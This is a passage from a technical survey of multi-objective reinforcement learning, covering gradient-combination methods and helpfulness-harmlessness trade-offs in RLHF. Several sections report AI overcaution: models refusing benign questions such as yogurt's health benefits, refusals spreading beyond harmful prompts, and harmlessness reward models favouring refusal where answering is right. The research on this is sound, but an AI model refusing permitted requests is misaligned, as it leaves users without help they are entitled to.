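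Nearly equal weights give almost the average, and putting nearly all the weight on the lowest value gives almost max-min. With a weight of 0.6 on the lower value and 0.4 on the higher, the best policy in the small example is the even mixture with (5, 5). Like max-min, the rule depends on the objectives' units. Doubling the task scores makes the same weights select A, because (20, 0) scores 8 and (6.7, 6.7) scores 6.7.

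Siddique and colleagues prove that a convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare, but this is true only if the agent may randomise and the set includes mixtures. If the agent must choose a single action in the small example, C has the highest Gini welfare but no weighted sum selects it. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, C scores 4, while A and B score 2 each.

Memory can also make an agent fairer, because the fairest next reward depends on what each objective has already received, as in the earlier example where the agent acts twice.

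Their three algorithms modify envelope Q-learning, described earlier. The first replaces the weighted sum with Gini welfare, the second adds past rewards to the state, and the third also allows random choice. They tested these on protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. The new algorithms had the highest Gini welfare in all three domains, as expected, since the methods they were compared with weren't designed to maximize it. More informatively, the third algorithm also had the highest average hypervolume in each domain, although its lead in advertising was well within the margin of error. In resource gathering, it had the highest welfare despite a less even distribution than the other two new algorithms, because it collected more in total.

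## Telling a real trade-off from interference in training

If a policy scores poorly on two objectives, either nothing better is attainable or training has missed a better policy. You can't tell which from the scores alone. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On problems from the AIME, a school competition, the original model got 29.8% right and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. After training with a standard method, it exceeded the limit in only 10.8%, but its accuracy fell to 23.1%. A second method, using the same model and rewards, did better on both objectives, with 29.4% accuracy and 6.5% of answers over the limit, so at least 6.3 of the 6.7 points of accuracy lost with the standard method were avoidable.

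### Checks on a disappointing policy

One check is to train a separate policy on each objective and score it on all of them. In the small example, A gives task and safety scores of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4). Suppose separate training produces A and B, while joint training produces C. Choosing between A and B by coin toss gives (5, 5) on average, which dominates C, so joint training has failed. Comparing C with the best score on each objective wouldn't show this, because no policy scores 10 on both.

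This check can prove that a policy is poor but not that it is good. In a large problem nobody knows the true front, so the designer can only compare the policy with points known to be reachable, such as specialists, their mixtures and the results of other algorithms. Specialists can also fall short of the best possible result on their own objective. On the hopping robot described earlier, several multi-objective agents beat a single-objective agent on its own reward. Specialists therefore give only an approximate upper limit, and *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) uses ten separately trained agents in this way for one network that learns ten robot-arm tasks.

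Another check is the angle between the objectives' gradients. An angle above 90 degrees means the gradients conflict, but only at the current policy, and this can happen at a poor policy as well as at an optimal one. Suppose the earlier policy that nearly always picks C is a softmax over adjustable scores, and it picks A and B 5% of the time each. The gradients are then 145 degrees apart, yet following their sum still improves both objectives. At the even mixture of A and B, the angle is 180 degrees and no policy is better on both.

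Some small step improves both objectives unless one gradient is zero or the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Gradients estimated from samples are almost never exactly opposite, so checking whether such a step exists is inconclusive near the Pareto front.

A more direct test is to measure whether training on one objective helps or harms another. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) used estimates of these effects to decide which robot-arm tasks to train together. The average success rate was 35% higher than with tasks grouped by gradient similarity.

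### One update by hand

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are

$$\mathbf{g}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{g}_2 = (-3, 4).$$

For a small step in direction $\mathbf{d}$, objective $i$ changes in proportion to $\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is its gradient. The two gradients are about 127 degrees apart, and a small step along their sum, (−2, 4), makes the first objective worse.

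The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest vector of the form $\alpha\mathbf{g}_1 + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{g}_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, give the solution for two objectives:

$$\alpha = \frac{(\mathbf{g}_2-\mathbf{g}_1)\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_1-\mathbf{g}_2\rVert^2} = \frac{28}{32} = 0.875,$$

cut off at 0 and 1 if necessary. The update is (0.5, 0.5).

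PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds the results:

$$\mathbf{g}_1 - \frac{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_2\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{g}_2 = (0.64,\ 0.48), \qquad \mathbf{g}_2 - \frac{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_1\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{g}_1 = (0,\ 4).$$

| Method | Update | Effect on objective 1 | Effect on objective 2 |
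|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −2 | 22 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | 0.64 | 16 |

MGDA and PCGrad both use weighted sums of the gradients, with weights that change at every step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the gradients. Here it multiplies the first gradient by 4 and the second by 1.12. At this point in training, any fixed weight between 0.75 and 0.89 on the first objective would also have helped both objectives. The benefit of MGDA and PCGrad is that they find a suitable weight automatically as the gradients change.

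Much of the trouble in this example comes from scale, because the second gradient is five times as long as the first. Dividing each gradient by its length before adding gives (0.4, 0.8), which helps both objectives. A sum of equally long gradients never hurts either objective when there are only two, but with three or more it can hurt one, because two similar gradients may outweigh a third.

### Where gradient methods stop

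MGDA stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where the shortest vector is zero, so no small step improves every objective. Hu and Luo note that Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient. Suppose a policy scores (4, 4), a small change would give (5, 3.5), and further changes in the same direction would lead to (7, 7). If every other small change also hurts an objective, MGDA stays at (4, 4). Training on a plain sum would take the step, because the total rises from 8 to 8.5.

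Kurin and colleagues prove that MGDA can stop wherever the plain sum can, and at other points too. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−3, 0), MGDA and PCGrad both produce a zero update, while the plain sum produces a nonzero one. In an experiment on recognising 40 facial attributes, MGDA ended with a higher training loss than the plain sum.

Even a stationary point on the front may not be what the user wants. In the small example, every mixture of A and B is Pareto-stationary, so an agent that reaches (9, 1) stays there even if the user would prefer (5, 5). A method therefore needs some other way to account for preferences.

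*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) also explains that these methods may never reach a Pareto-optimal policy if they compute the weights from the same noisy gradients they multiply, because the correlated errors bias the average update. The paper's remedy is to average the weights over successive updates.

### Adding preferences and constraints

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduce CoMOGA, which turns the objectives into constraints on each update. In its simplest form, it looks for the smallest parameter change $\mathbf{d}$ that satisfies

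$$\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{d} \geq \omega_i\,\epsilon\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert \quad \text{for every objective } i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the user's preference weight and $\epsilon$ is the largest step allowed. The right side is a share of what objective $i$ could gain if the agent pursued it alone. The change must also keep the estimated costs within their limits. If the current policy already violates a limit, CoMOGA ignores the objectives and only reduces the costs. Finally, it shortens the change if it is longer than $\epsilon$.

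In the worked example, with $\epsilon = 1$ and equal preferences, the change is (0.5, 1) before shortening. The objectives gain 0.5 and 2.5, each half of what that objective could gain alone.

For finite problems with a strictly feasible policy, Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of CoMOGA converges to a policy that meets the constraints and is not dominated by any other feasible policy. They tested CoMOGA on four navigation tasks and on two tasks in which a legged robot had to follow speed commands and save energy under three constraints. It met every constraint and had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks. On six other tasks without constraints, it had the highest hypervolume on three.

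Kim and colleagues also replaced parts of the method on the legged robots. Constraint handling became unstable when they used Lagrange multipliers. When they replaced the conflict-averse update with a weighted sum, the robots still met the constraints but hypervolume fell. This is direct evidence that avoiding gradient conflict can help in a multi-objective problem. But they warn that a method that never lets an objective fall may cover only a narrow part of the front.

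Gu and colleagues also switch between improving the objectives and repairing a violated constraint. On a simulated walker with a cost limit of 1.5, their method scored over 600 for movement and over 800 for height. LP3, which learns preferences and policies together, scored about 250 and 800. Gu and colleagues' convergence guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those saved during training, not to the last one.

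Hu and Luo use MGDA's weights to build a whole front. Their method, PA2D-MORL, keeps a population of policies and groups them by the region of the front they are heading towards. It randomly picks a good policy from each region and trains it with the weights that help every objective. After a third of the training, it uses half of its updates to fill gaps and extend the ends of the front, which can mean making one objective worse to improve another.

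PA2D-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all seven robot tasks. On a two-legged walker it scored 5.74 million, compared with 4.85 million for PGMORL, the leading earlier method, but on a running robot the two were practically tied. Without the gap-filling step, PA2D-MORL beat PGMORL on only three of the seven tasks, so moving in directions that help every objective was only part of its advantage.

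### Conflicting preferences in language models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, RACO, learns directly from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, without a reward model or trial and error. RACO builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which searches around the average gradient, within a fraction $c$ of that gradient's length, for the direction that maximizes the smallest gain across objectives.

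In the worked example, the average gradient is (−1, 2). With $c = 0.4$, CAGrad changes it to about (−0.11, 2), so the update still hurts the first objective, though much less. RACO starts from the user's weighted average rather than the plain average. It also caps each objective's influence on the correction at the user's weight for that objective, because the correction can otherwise favour an objective the user cares little about.

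Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted sum of losses. RACO's correction can change the path training takes and which stationary point it reaches, but training on the weighted sum without the correction could stop at the same point.

One test of RACO used nearly 93,000 pairs of summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the objectives required opposite changes in those pairs. This conflict is in the data itself, much as a request for dangerous instructions sets helpfulness against harmlessness. When quality had a weight of 0.8, all three methods tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved quality, but only RACO also improved brevity.

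The results on safety were less clear. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO's answers beat those of two earlier methods in 47% to 71% of comparisons across four models, according to an AI judge that prioritized harmlessness. Three of the eight win rates were below 50%.

### Giving conflicting objectives separate policies

If objectives require very different behaviour, one option is to stop training a single policy on all of them. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, measure conflict by how differently the best policies behave. Suppose mixtures of $K$ basic policies are enough to serve every preference. Let $d_k$ be the share of visits that policy $k$ makes to each state and action at a given time step, and $\bar d$ the average over the policies. The conflict coefficient is the largest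 value, over policies and time steps, of

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d_k(s,a)-\bar d(s,a)\big)^2}{\bar d(s,a)} .$$

The coefficient is 0 if the policies behave identically and at most $K-1$ for $K$ policies. In the small example, A and B have nothing in common, so it is 1, the maximum for two policies. Unlike the angle between gradients, the coefficient doesn't depend on the current stage of training, but calculating it requires knowing the best policies. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost during learning that grows with the square root of one plus the coefficient, so raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increases the bound by about 41% if nothing else changes.

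The practical algorithm keeps several policies and assigns each recorded run to the policy that scores best under the current preference. Each policy learns only from the runs assigned to it. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 85.6%, compared with 82.0% for the best earlier method tested and 81.3% when runs were assigned to policies at random, so having more policies doesn't alone explain the gain. On three simulated robots, hypervolume was 7% to 14% higher than with the best earlier method in the main comparison, although the ranges of results overlapped on two of the robots.

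In a simpler environment, Zhang and colleagues moved two goals further apart. As they did, the coefficient rose from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1.00, and the reduction in lost reward from routing rose from 0 to 5.8 and then to 36.0. Routing helped more as the conflict grew, but the coefficient was a poor predictor of how much more.

### Normalising each reward separately

The standard method in the mathematics example was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and the program adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other earns both rewards, the scores are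 the same, so training favours an answer that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns a single reward.

GDPO, the second method in that example, normalises each reward before adding them. An answer that earns both rewards then scores 1.41, and one that earns neither scores −1.41. A final step rescales the scores across the whole batch. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not work. In a test on calling software tools, a model trained this way produced the required format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

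Liu and colleagues compared GDPO and GRPO on 15 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 and was more accurate in 10. But normalising can't remove a real conflict. If every answer earns exactly one of two rewards, the rewards cancel both before and after normalisation.

Training can also favor an easy reward at the expense of a harder one. The models learned to keep answers short within about 100 training steps, and accuracy fell at first. For a larger model, halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than one percentage point. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct had more effect. With GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition changes the objective as well as the training, because a short wrong answer no longer receives any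 reward.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes another way to balance rewards under GRPO, based on an earlier method called GradNorm. The method adjusts the objectives' weights during training to move their gradient lengths towards targets that depend on how fast each objective is improving.

### Does a tuned weighted sum do as well?

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether special gradient methods are worth using. Kurin and colleagues compared several of them, including MGDA and PCGrad, with the plain sum on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks. They gave every method the same standard improvements, such as normalised rewards, a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large network parameters. No method was significantly better than the plain sum. They believe earlier work underestimated the plain sum partly because it did not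 normalise rewards, which is consistent with the effect of scale in the worked example.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion from large experiments on language and vision, in which the specialized methods achieved nothing that ordinary training could not. Kurin and colleagues suggest that such methods may help mainly by preventing overfitting, which simpler techniques can also do. They don't rule out cases where the plain sum does worse, and for the 50-task test they reused hyperparameters tuned on 10 tasks.

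These studies concern multi-task learning, in which one network learns separate tasks. A large enough network might do all of them well, and performance is usually measured by average success, so a plain sum of the objectives is a suitable training target. A robot that must balance speed against energy in the same movement faces a real trade-off, and researchers evaluate the whole Pareto front. The studies are therefore a strong reason to normalise rewards and tune the weights first, but they don't refute Kim and colleagues' result on legged robots.

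Newer results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusted the weights for a language model's rewards according to their gradients. This gave better fronts than fixed weights with two training algorithms, including GRPO, but with a third it improved only conciseness and clarity. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, choosing which robot-arm tasks to train together raised the success rate by 21% compared with multi-task optimisers. Choosing which tasks to train together may therefore matter more than how to combine their gradients. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) keeps PCGrad's projections but gives them an order of priority. It treats a robot's task objectives separately from its regularisers,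 which discourage undesirable behaviour.

PCGrad and MGDA also take longer to train as the number of objectives grows, because they need a separate gradient for each one. On the 50 robot-arm tasks, a run with either took more than a week, while the plain sum took about 15 hours. In the same time, a designer could train the sum at least eleven times with different weights. With two objectives the extra time is much smaller, so it is reasonable to try a gradient method alongside a tuned weighted sum.

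## Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

When a user asks for dangerous instructions, a chatbot's aims of being helpful and harmless conflict, because an answer that gives the user what they want also does harm. Researchers have applied both Pareto-front and constraint methods to this conflict.

Both build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the version that existed before this training. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

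$$\pi(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula treats a whole answer as one action, so the problem resembles the small example, in which actions A, B and C have task and safety scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Without the penalty, raising the task weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the average task score from 0 to 10. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that picks each action equally often, the score rises only from 4.4 to 5.3. The penalty therefore makes it easier to steer the model with a weighted sum, but it also keeps some probability on C.

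### Averaging separately trained models

To avoid training a model for every weighting of the objectives, Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains only one per objective, all from the same starting point, and averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta^{(m)} .$$

As Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, this relies on an assumption of linearity: moving along the straight line between two sets of parameters has to produce the right trade-offs. A made-up network with two parameters shows how restrictive that is. Let its rewards be

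$$R_1 = -\big(\theta_1^2 + 9\,\theta_2^2\big), \qquad R_2 = -\big(9(\theta_1-1)^2 + (\theta_2-1)^2\big).$$

The specialists sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), earns −2.5 on each objective. The network at (0.9, 0.1) earns −0.9 on each, so it dominates the average. If both rewards fell from their peaks at the same rates in every direction, the averaged parameters would be optimal for every weighting. This isn't guaranteed in a large network, but models that start from the same point and stay close to the reference model may come close enough to this condition for the method to be useful.

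Bone Soups, a later variant, trains each starting model on a mixture of the rewards. Lee and colleagues found that the Pareto front collapsed for some mixture values, including one that the original Bone Soups paper recommended.

### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

A single model can also learn all the trade-offs if its prompt includes the user's weights, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The designer must then choose which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues trained such models with several fixed distributions of weights and found no single good choice. Drawing weights mostly near one half was the best of three options for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

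Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, larger equal values favour weightings near one half, and values below 1 favour the extremes. The training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \text{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\Big[\sum_m w_m V_m(\theta,\mathbf{w})\Big],$$

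where $V_m(\theta,\mathbf{w})$ is the average reward on objective $m$ when the model reads the weights $\mathbf{w}$. In each round, the program first estimates how the weighted reward would change with each $\alpha_i$ and moves the distribution towards weightings with low reward. It then trains the model on weights from the new distribution. For the first step, it replaces each reward by a smoothed rank within the batch, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate.

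Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for BeaverTails, a dataset of about 30,000 training prompts, many of them harmful. Panacea, the third method, is an earlier single model that takes the user's weights through extra parameters instead of through the prompt.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Lowest weighted reward, harmless and helpful |
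|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 0.76 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded the one those models produced. MAESTRO uses less compute mostly because it trains one model once, which a fixed distribution would also allow. On the task of writing good and faithful summaries of Reddit posts, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly the same hypervolume.

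A weakness of the objective is that it selects the weighting with the lowest reward, which may not be the one where the model falls furthest short of what it could achieve. In the small example without the penalty, an optimal policy scores 5 at equal weights and 10 at either extreme. The distribution would keep moving towards equal weights even though the policy could not improve there.

### Safe RLHF and what an average permits

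Safe RLHF, also from 2023, treats harmlessness as a constraint. Its developers collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm and trained a reward model $r$ on the first and a cost model $c$ on the second. The language model then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \leq d ,$$

where KL measures the drift from the reference model. In the original version the limit $d$ is 0, and a positive cost marks an answer as harmful. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier and the usual primal-dual updates. Later researchers have reused the 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models, and a dataset of about 30,000 prompts with paired answers.

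The limit applies to the average over prompts. Suppose the model's answers to 90% of prompts have a cost of −1 and its answers to the other 10% have a cost of +5. The average is

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 5 = -0.4 ,$$

so the model meets the limit of 0 while one prompt in ten gets a harmful answer. The harmful answers could cost as much as +9 before the average reached zero. If they cost only +1, half of all answers could be harmful.

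When a constraint limits the average cost to zero, lowering the cost of harmless answers allows more harmful ones. If harmless answers cost −1 and harmful ones cost +5, at most 17% of answers can be harmful. If the cost of each harmless answer falls to −2, perhaps because the model adds more warnings, the limit rises to 29%. Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to all others would prevent this, because the average cost would then equal the share of harmful answers. Other researchers have replaced the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

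### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) criticises both the cost model and the multiplier. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe and from comparisons of which answer is more harmful. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so five answers give 5 labels and 10 comparisons. Even when two answers are both safe, comparing them pushes up the cost of the less safe one. The paper constructs a case with five answers in which this effect gives a safe answer a positive cost.

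They also found that the cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even in harmless contexts. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the model classed an answer that advised calling a locksmith as unsafe. They replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits the problem with averages. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher.

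The new method, CS-RLHF, replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ on any excess over the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\ 0\big),$$

again with a penalty for drift. Pandit and colleagues state that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The bound on the violation is correct if rewards can't be negative. If they can, two policies may differ in reward by $2R_{\max}$, and the penalty has to be twice as large.

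As with the capped multipliers described earlier, a much smaller penalty is enough if it exceeds the optimal multiplier. The designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance, but can choose a generous penalty. But the penalty switches on and off at the limit, so training updates can keep changing direction there.

Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's answers in about 60% of comparisons, both for helpfulness and for harmlessness. This held for ordinary prompts and for "jailbreaks" written to get around safety training. The figure reflects the new cost model and the fixed penalty together. Although the method is called "certifiable", Pandit and colleagues say its objective enforces safety on average, not for each answer. An average over training prompts is especially weak protection against people who search for prompts on which the model fails.

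### Making the last model settle

A company usually releases the last model that training produces, while ordinary primal-dual methods guarantee only the average over all of them. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Each round of their method first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to correct the actual update. One way to predict is to assume that the gradient will keep changing as it has just changed, which replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with

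$$2g_t - g_{t-1} .$$

In the gradual version of the small example, the policy and the multiplier circle the right answer. With both step sizes at 0.01 and ordinary simultaneous updates, the swings grow by about 37% over each cycle of 63 rounds. If both updates use the extrapolated gradient, the swings shrink by about 27% over the same number of rounds.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the last policy and multiplier are from the optimum, and this bound shrinks by a constant factor each round. They assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every answer some minimum probability. The result applies when each update is exact and directly changes the probabilities of whole answers. For a neural network, they prove only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

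An experiment on Alpaca-7B compared optimistic and ordinary versions of the method, using Safe RLHF's data, reward model and cost model, with deliberately large step sizes. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety. This shows that the optimistic version's prediction helps when training is close to unstable, but a smaller step size might also have helped the ordinary version.

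### Setting the price after training

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. Their method, LARA, uses the formula for the best policy with the reward $r - \lambda c$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Only the multiplier $\lambda$ is unknown. Because the dual function is convex, raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$. The designer can therefore collect several answers to each of a small set of prompts, estimate the average cost for any $\lambda$ by reweighting those answers, and find the right value by binary search.

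In the small example, with $\beta = 1$, a uniform reference policy and a required safety of at least 4, the search gives a multiplier of about 0.96. The policy picks A 56% of the time, B 38% and C 6%, for an average of about (5.9, 4.0). The penalty for drift makes this policy unique, so it doesn't jump between A and B as it did in primal-dual training.

To use the multiplier, LARA can generate several answers and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, a procedure called best-of-N. This only approximates $\pi_\lambda$, and the approximation can be poor. In the small example, the best of four answers would be A 80% of the time, with an average safety score of only 1.9. The approximation was better in experiments with real prompts, where the calibrated multiplier kept the average cost at about its limit.

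Those experiments used two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, and reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. For Llama, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. Best-of-N gave very harmful answers with a multiplier of 0, and with 2 it lost helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness. At 0.6, its answers were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, which retrains the model directly on pairs of answers, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off among the methods tested. LARA is therefore mainly useful when retraining takes too much compute or the safety limit changes often, although generating several answers to each prompt increases the compute needed for every reply.

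### Prompts that leave no room for both aims

The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly. Lee and colleagues had an ordinary fine-tuned model answer BeaverTails prompts and compared how the two reward models ranked pairs of answers. The rankings matched for only 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scores would match for 50%. In the summarization task, the rankings for summary quality and faithfulness matched for 44% of pairs, which explains why there was little trade-off to learn.

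In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace much of the conflict to the training prompts. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to prompts from a safety dataset. Over 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling more answers didn't improve the best scores, and training on the larger samples didn't help either. When they trained a model for helpfulness and harmlessness one after the other, its answers were harmless at least 97.5% of the time, but it won only 34% to 46% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 50% for the model before this training.

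Their method, MORA, changes the prompts in five steps:

1. Find prompts whose answers score poorly on one aim, usually helpfulness.
2. Have a language model merge each one with a prompt that serves the other aim, in several versions.
3. Sample answers to each version and keep the versions that produce both safe and unsafe answers.
4. Choose the version with the largest gap in helpfulness between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one.
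5. Train the model to prefer the first of these answers to the second.

Huang and colleagues replaced the safety-only data with 5,856 such examples. A Llama-3 model trained on both aims at once was then harmless in 96.5% of tests and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 94.0% and 70.1% for the best earlier method on average. In a separate test, they kept the original safety data and added up to 5,000 new examples. Helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, while the harmless rate stayed above 97%.

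The gains are large, but they don't show that the underlying trade-off is gone. The tests measured harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on a separate set of general instructions. A model could score perfectly on both by refusing the first kind and answering the second, so these measures don't have to conflict. MORA is better described as removing interference in training, where safety-only examples teach the model to refuse and the refusals spread to other prompts. A request that is harmful under every interpretation still forces a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness. Sampling from one model also can't prove that a prompt has no better answer, since the model may never produce it.

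### Neurons that serve one aim and suppress the other

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked inside reward models for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on comparisons of helpfulness, harmlessness, or both from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset. In each model, they identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on the kind of data it was trained on and switched them off.

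In the harmlessness models, accuracy fell by 12 points on safety tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 points on safety tests. The neurons for one aim thus tended to reduce performance on the other.

The two kinds of model also relied on many of the same neurons. About 50% overlapped, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random. In models trained on both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered safety by 10 points and helpfulness by 4.4, while switching off the unshared ones lowered scores by at most 1.2. Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the single-aim models into the models trained on both. On safety tests, copies from the two sources usually pushed these models in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests the effect was close to zero, so the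 evidence for a direct clash there is weak.

Part of the result may reflect a simple preference for refusing or answering. One benchmark, XSTest, contains requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer:

| Reward models trained on | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 99% | 6% |
| Helpfulness | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

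The harmlessness models nearly always preferred a refusal, and the helpfulness models nearly always preferred an answer. Switching off neurons that favour refusal would raise the helpfulness score and lower the harmlessness score even if the model had no understanding of harm. Tanwar and Atanasova report that mixed models often do worse than specialised ones, which is true here for each score taken separately. But only the mixed models did fairly well on both scores, as a chatbot needs to.

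### A front drawn in learned scores

All the fronts described here plot scores from reward models, so moving a front outward improves the qualities people want only as far as the scores track them. In the work on MAESTRO, for example, "humour" is the output of a classifier that favours short, casual replies, so a model can raise its humour score by writing less.

Lee and colleagues found a clearer failure in the harmlessness scores for HH-RLHF. When the user put most of the weight on harmlessness, the trained models refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them low scores. In that part of the front, the models became less helpful and, by the second model's scores, less harmless.

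Scoring the same answers with reward models not used in training is an easy way to check for overfitting. MAESTRO stayed ahead under this test on both assistant datasets. Rewards-in-Context, a method that asks the model for particular reward values, fell far behind the methods trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests it had overfit to its own reward models.

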